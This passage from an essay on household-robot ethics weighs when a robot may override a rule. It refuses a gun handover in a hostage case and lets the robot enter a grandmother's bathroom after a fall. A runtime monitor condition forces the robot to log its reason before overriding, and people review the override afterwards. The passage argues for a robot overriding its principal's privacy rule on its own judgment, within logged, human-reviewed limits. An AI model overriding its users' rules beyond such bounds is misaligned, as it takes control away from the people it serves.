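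Very little of this applies to the gun. A review the next morning can't reverse a shooting, and it does little to deter a thief holding the daughter hostage or a teenager too angry to think about tomorrow. The robot might not know who was really making the request. The daughter's need could be as urgent as the patient's, but the case for break-glass access also depends on being able to tolerate mistakes and hold someone responsible for them.

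Entering the bathroom is much more like opening the patient's record. If the robot hears a fall and gets no answer, it could override the privacy rule and go in. Entering on a false alarm would embarrass the grandmother, but staying outside could leave her on the floor for hours. The robot could limit the intrusion by knocking first and sending no video to anyone unless she needs help.

Part of the accounting is enforceable by halting. The monitor can keep the door closed until the robot has recorded the reason for the override:

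always (override → reason already logged)

The log entry should take a fraction of a second, so it wouldn't noticeably delay help. A person has the duty to carry out the later review, and the robot can only send reminders. The grandmother should be able to take part in that review because the robot overrode her privacy. If the noise was a dropped shampoo bottle, she may want the robot to knock twice next time.
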